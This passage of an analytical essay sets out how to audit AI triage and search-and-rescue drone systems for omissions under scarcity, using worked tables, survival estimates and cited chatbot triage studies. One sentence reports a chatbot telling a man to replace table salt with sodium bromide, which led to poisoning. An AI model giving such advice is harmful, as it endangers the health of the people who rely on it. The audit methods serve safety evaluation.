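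Humans also make triage errors, and a fair test measures those errors in the same way. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses assigned the same triage level as physicians to 53.1% of about 1,500 children. ChatGPT 4o, now an old model, matched the physicians for 76.1% of the children, and Grok 3 for 47.0%. These figures measure agreement with physicians, who can be wrong, and not how the children fared. None of these studies covers dispatch software, where a caller given a low priority may have no other way to get an ambulance.

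### When advice becomes a queue

NOHARM and the chatbot tests present one patient at a time, so recommending help for one person never takes it away from another. If a tester judged A, B and C separately, the right answer for each would be prompt treatment, and any plan for a single medic would fail because someone would have to wait.

Testing patients separately also hides the harm that overtriage does to other people through crowding, a harm that *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* notes. Suppose 100 people consult a chatbot, 20 of them have emergencies, and the hospital can see 20 people in time. If the chatbot sends everyone and the hospital sees them in random order, an average of four emergency patients get care in time. If the chatbot instead misses two emergencies and sends only the other 18, undertriage rises from zero to 10%, but all 18 get care in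 time.

### An omission audit

A rescue service can test for omissions under scarcity with a procedure like this:

1. List everyone whom the service could have helped, including people the system never found.
2. State the baseline, and estimate each person's chance of survival under it.
3. Estimate each person's chance under what the system actually did. Record any fall as an omission or a commission, with its cause.
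4. Report omissions and commissions separately, by severity and by group. Show gains as well, but don't let one person's gain cancel another's loss.
5. Log every decision to wait, including the decision to ignore a possible casualty.
6. Repeat the test with more casualties, fewer casualties and different numbers of medics.

Suppose the service audits a run in which C lies behind a wall and the drone finds only A and B. The system correctly ranks B before A, then waits six minutes for an operator to approve the plan. B's chance falls by 0.01 a minute, from 0.90 to 0.84. Suppose the wait also lowers A's chance in the second slot from 0.10 to 0.08. The baseline is B then C with no wait, the best plan for a team that knows about all three. The service decided in advance that a loss of 0.20 or more is severe and a loss of 0.05 to 0.19 is moderate.

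| Casualty | Location | Chance under baseline | Chance under system | Loss from omission | Loss from commission | Severity | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Open ground | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | None | Gained 0.08 from C's slot |
| B | Open ground | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0 | Moderate | Six-minute wait for approval |
| C | Behind a wall | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 | Severe | Drone did not find C |
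| Total | | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.26 | 0 | | |

An evaluator who looked only at the drone's list would have found the right order of treatment and no injuries. The full table shows 0.18 fewer expected survivors and suggests two repairs, one to the search pattern and one to the approval process. If the baseline were inaction, the table would show no losses. DARPA's comparison with unaided medics would show whether the machines helped, but it could miss C if the medics also failed to look behind the wall.

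After a real disaster, the hardest part is compiling a complete list of casualties. An auditor can estimate how many people are missing from the list by comparing two independent searches. Suppose drones found 80 people and a ground team found 70, with 56 people on both lists. The drones found 56 of the ground team's 70, or 80%. If they also found 80% of all casualties, there were about 100. Together the two searches found 94 people, so both missed about six. This estimate is too low if the same people are hard for both searches to find, as people under rubble probably are.

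Auditors can also check what the system rejected. If a drone ignored 2,000 warm shapes and kept the images, a reviewer could examine a random sample of 200. Finding four people among them would suggest that the drone had ignored about 40 in all. Survival records are a poor substitute for this check, because people the system passes over die more often, which makes its low forecasts of their survival seem correct.

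The log of waits should record when each wait began and ended, what information the system had, what other actions were available and the reason for waiting. Without a log, advice to wait leaves little evidence. Digital Trends' *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem* describes a man who went to hospital with bromide poisoning after ChatGPT told him to replace table salt with sodium bromide. His doctors couldn't see the conversation. They could still identify the poison, but a blood test can't show that a chatbot told someone to wait until morning.

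Comparing groups takes many incidents. One run can show that C lay behind a wall, but not that the system generally misses people indoors. Even large tests can be inconclusive. Ramaswamy and colleagues found undertriage in 17.0% of responses for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, but their data were compatible with anything from a difference of about 8 points in one direction to 14 in the other. If cases were independent, a service would need about 2,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.7 points.

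An omission that did no harm in the first test can do harm when the load changes. The next table shows the loss from failing to find C when nobody waits for approval and the system chooses the best plan for the people it knows about.

| Treatment available | Expected survivors if the drone finds C | Expected survivors if it does not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One medic, one slot | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0 |
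| One medic, two slots | 1.80 | 1.70 | 0.10 |
| Two medics, two slots each | 2.10 | 1.90 | 0.20 |

With one slot, the medic would treat B whether or not the drone found C. With two medics, one could treat A while the other treated B, and either could then treat C. A service that tested its drone only during severe shortages could conclude that failing to find people behind walls did no harm, and then lose more lives to the same fault after hiring a second medic.
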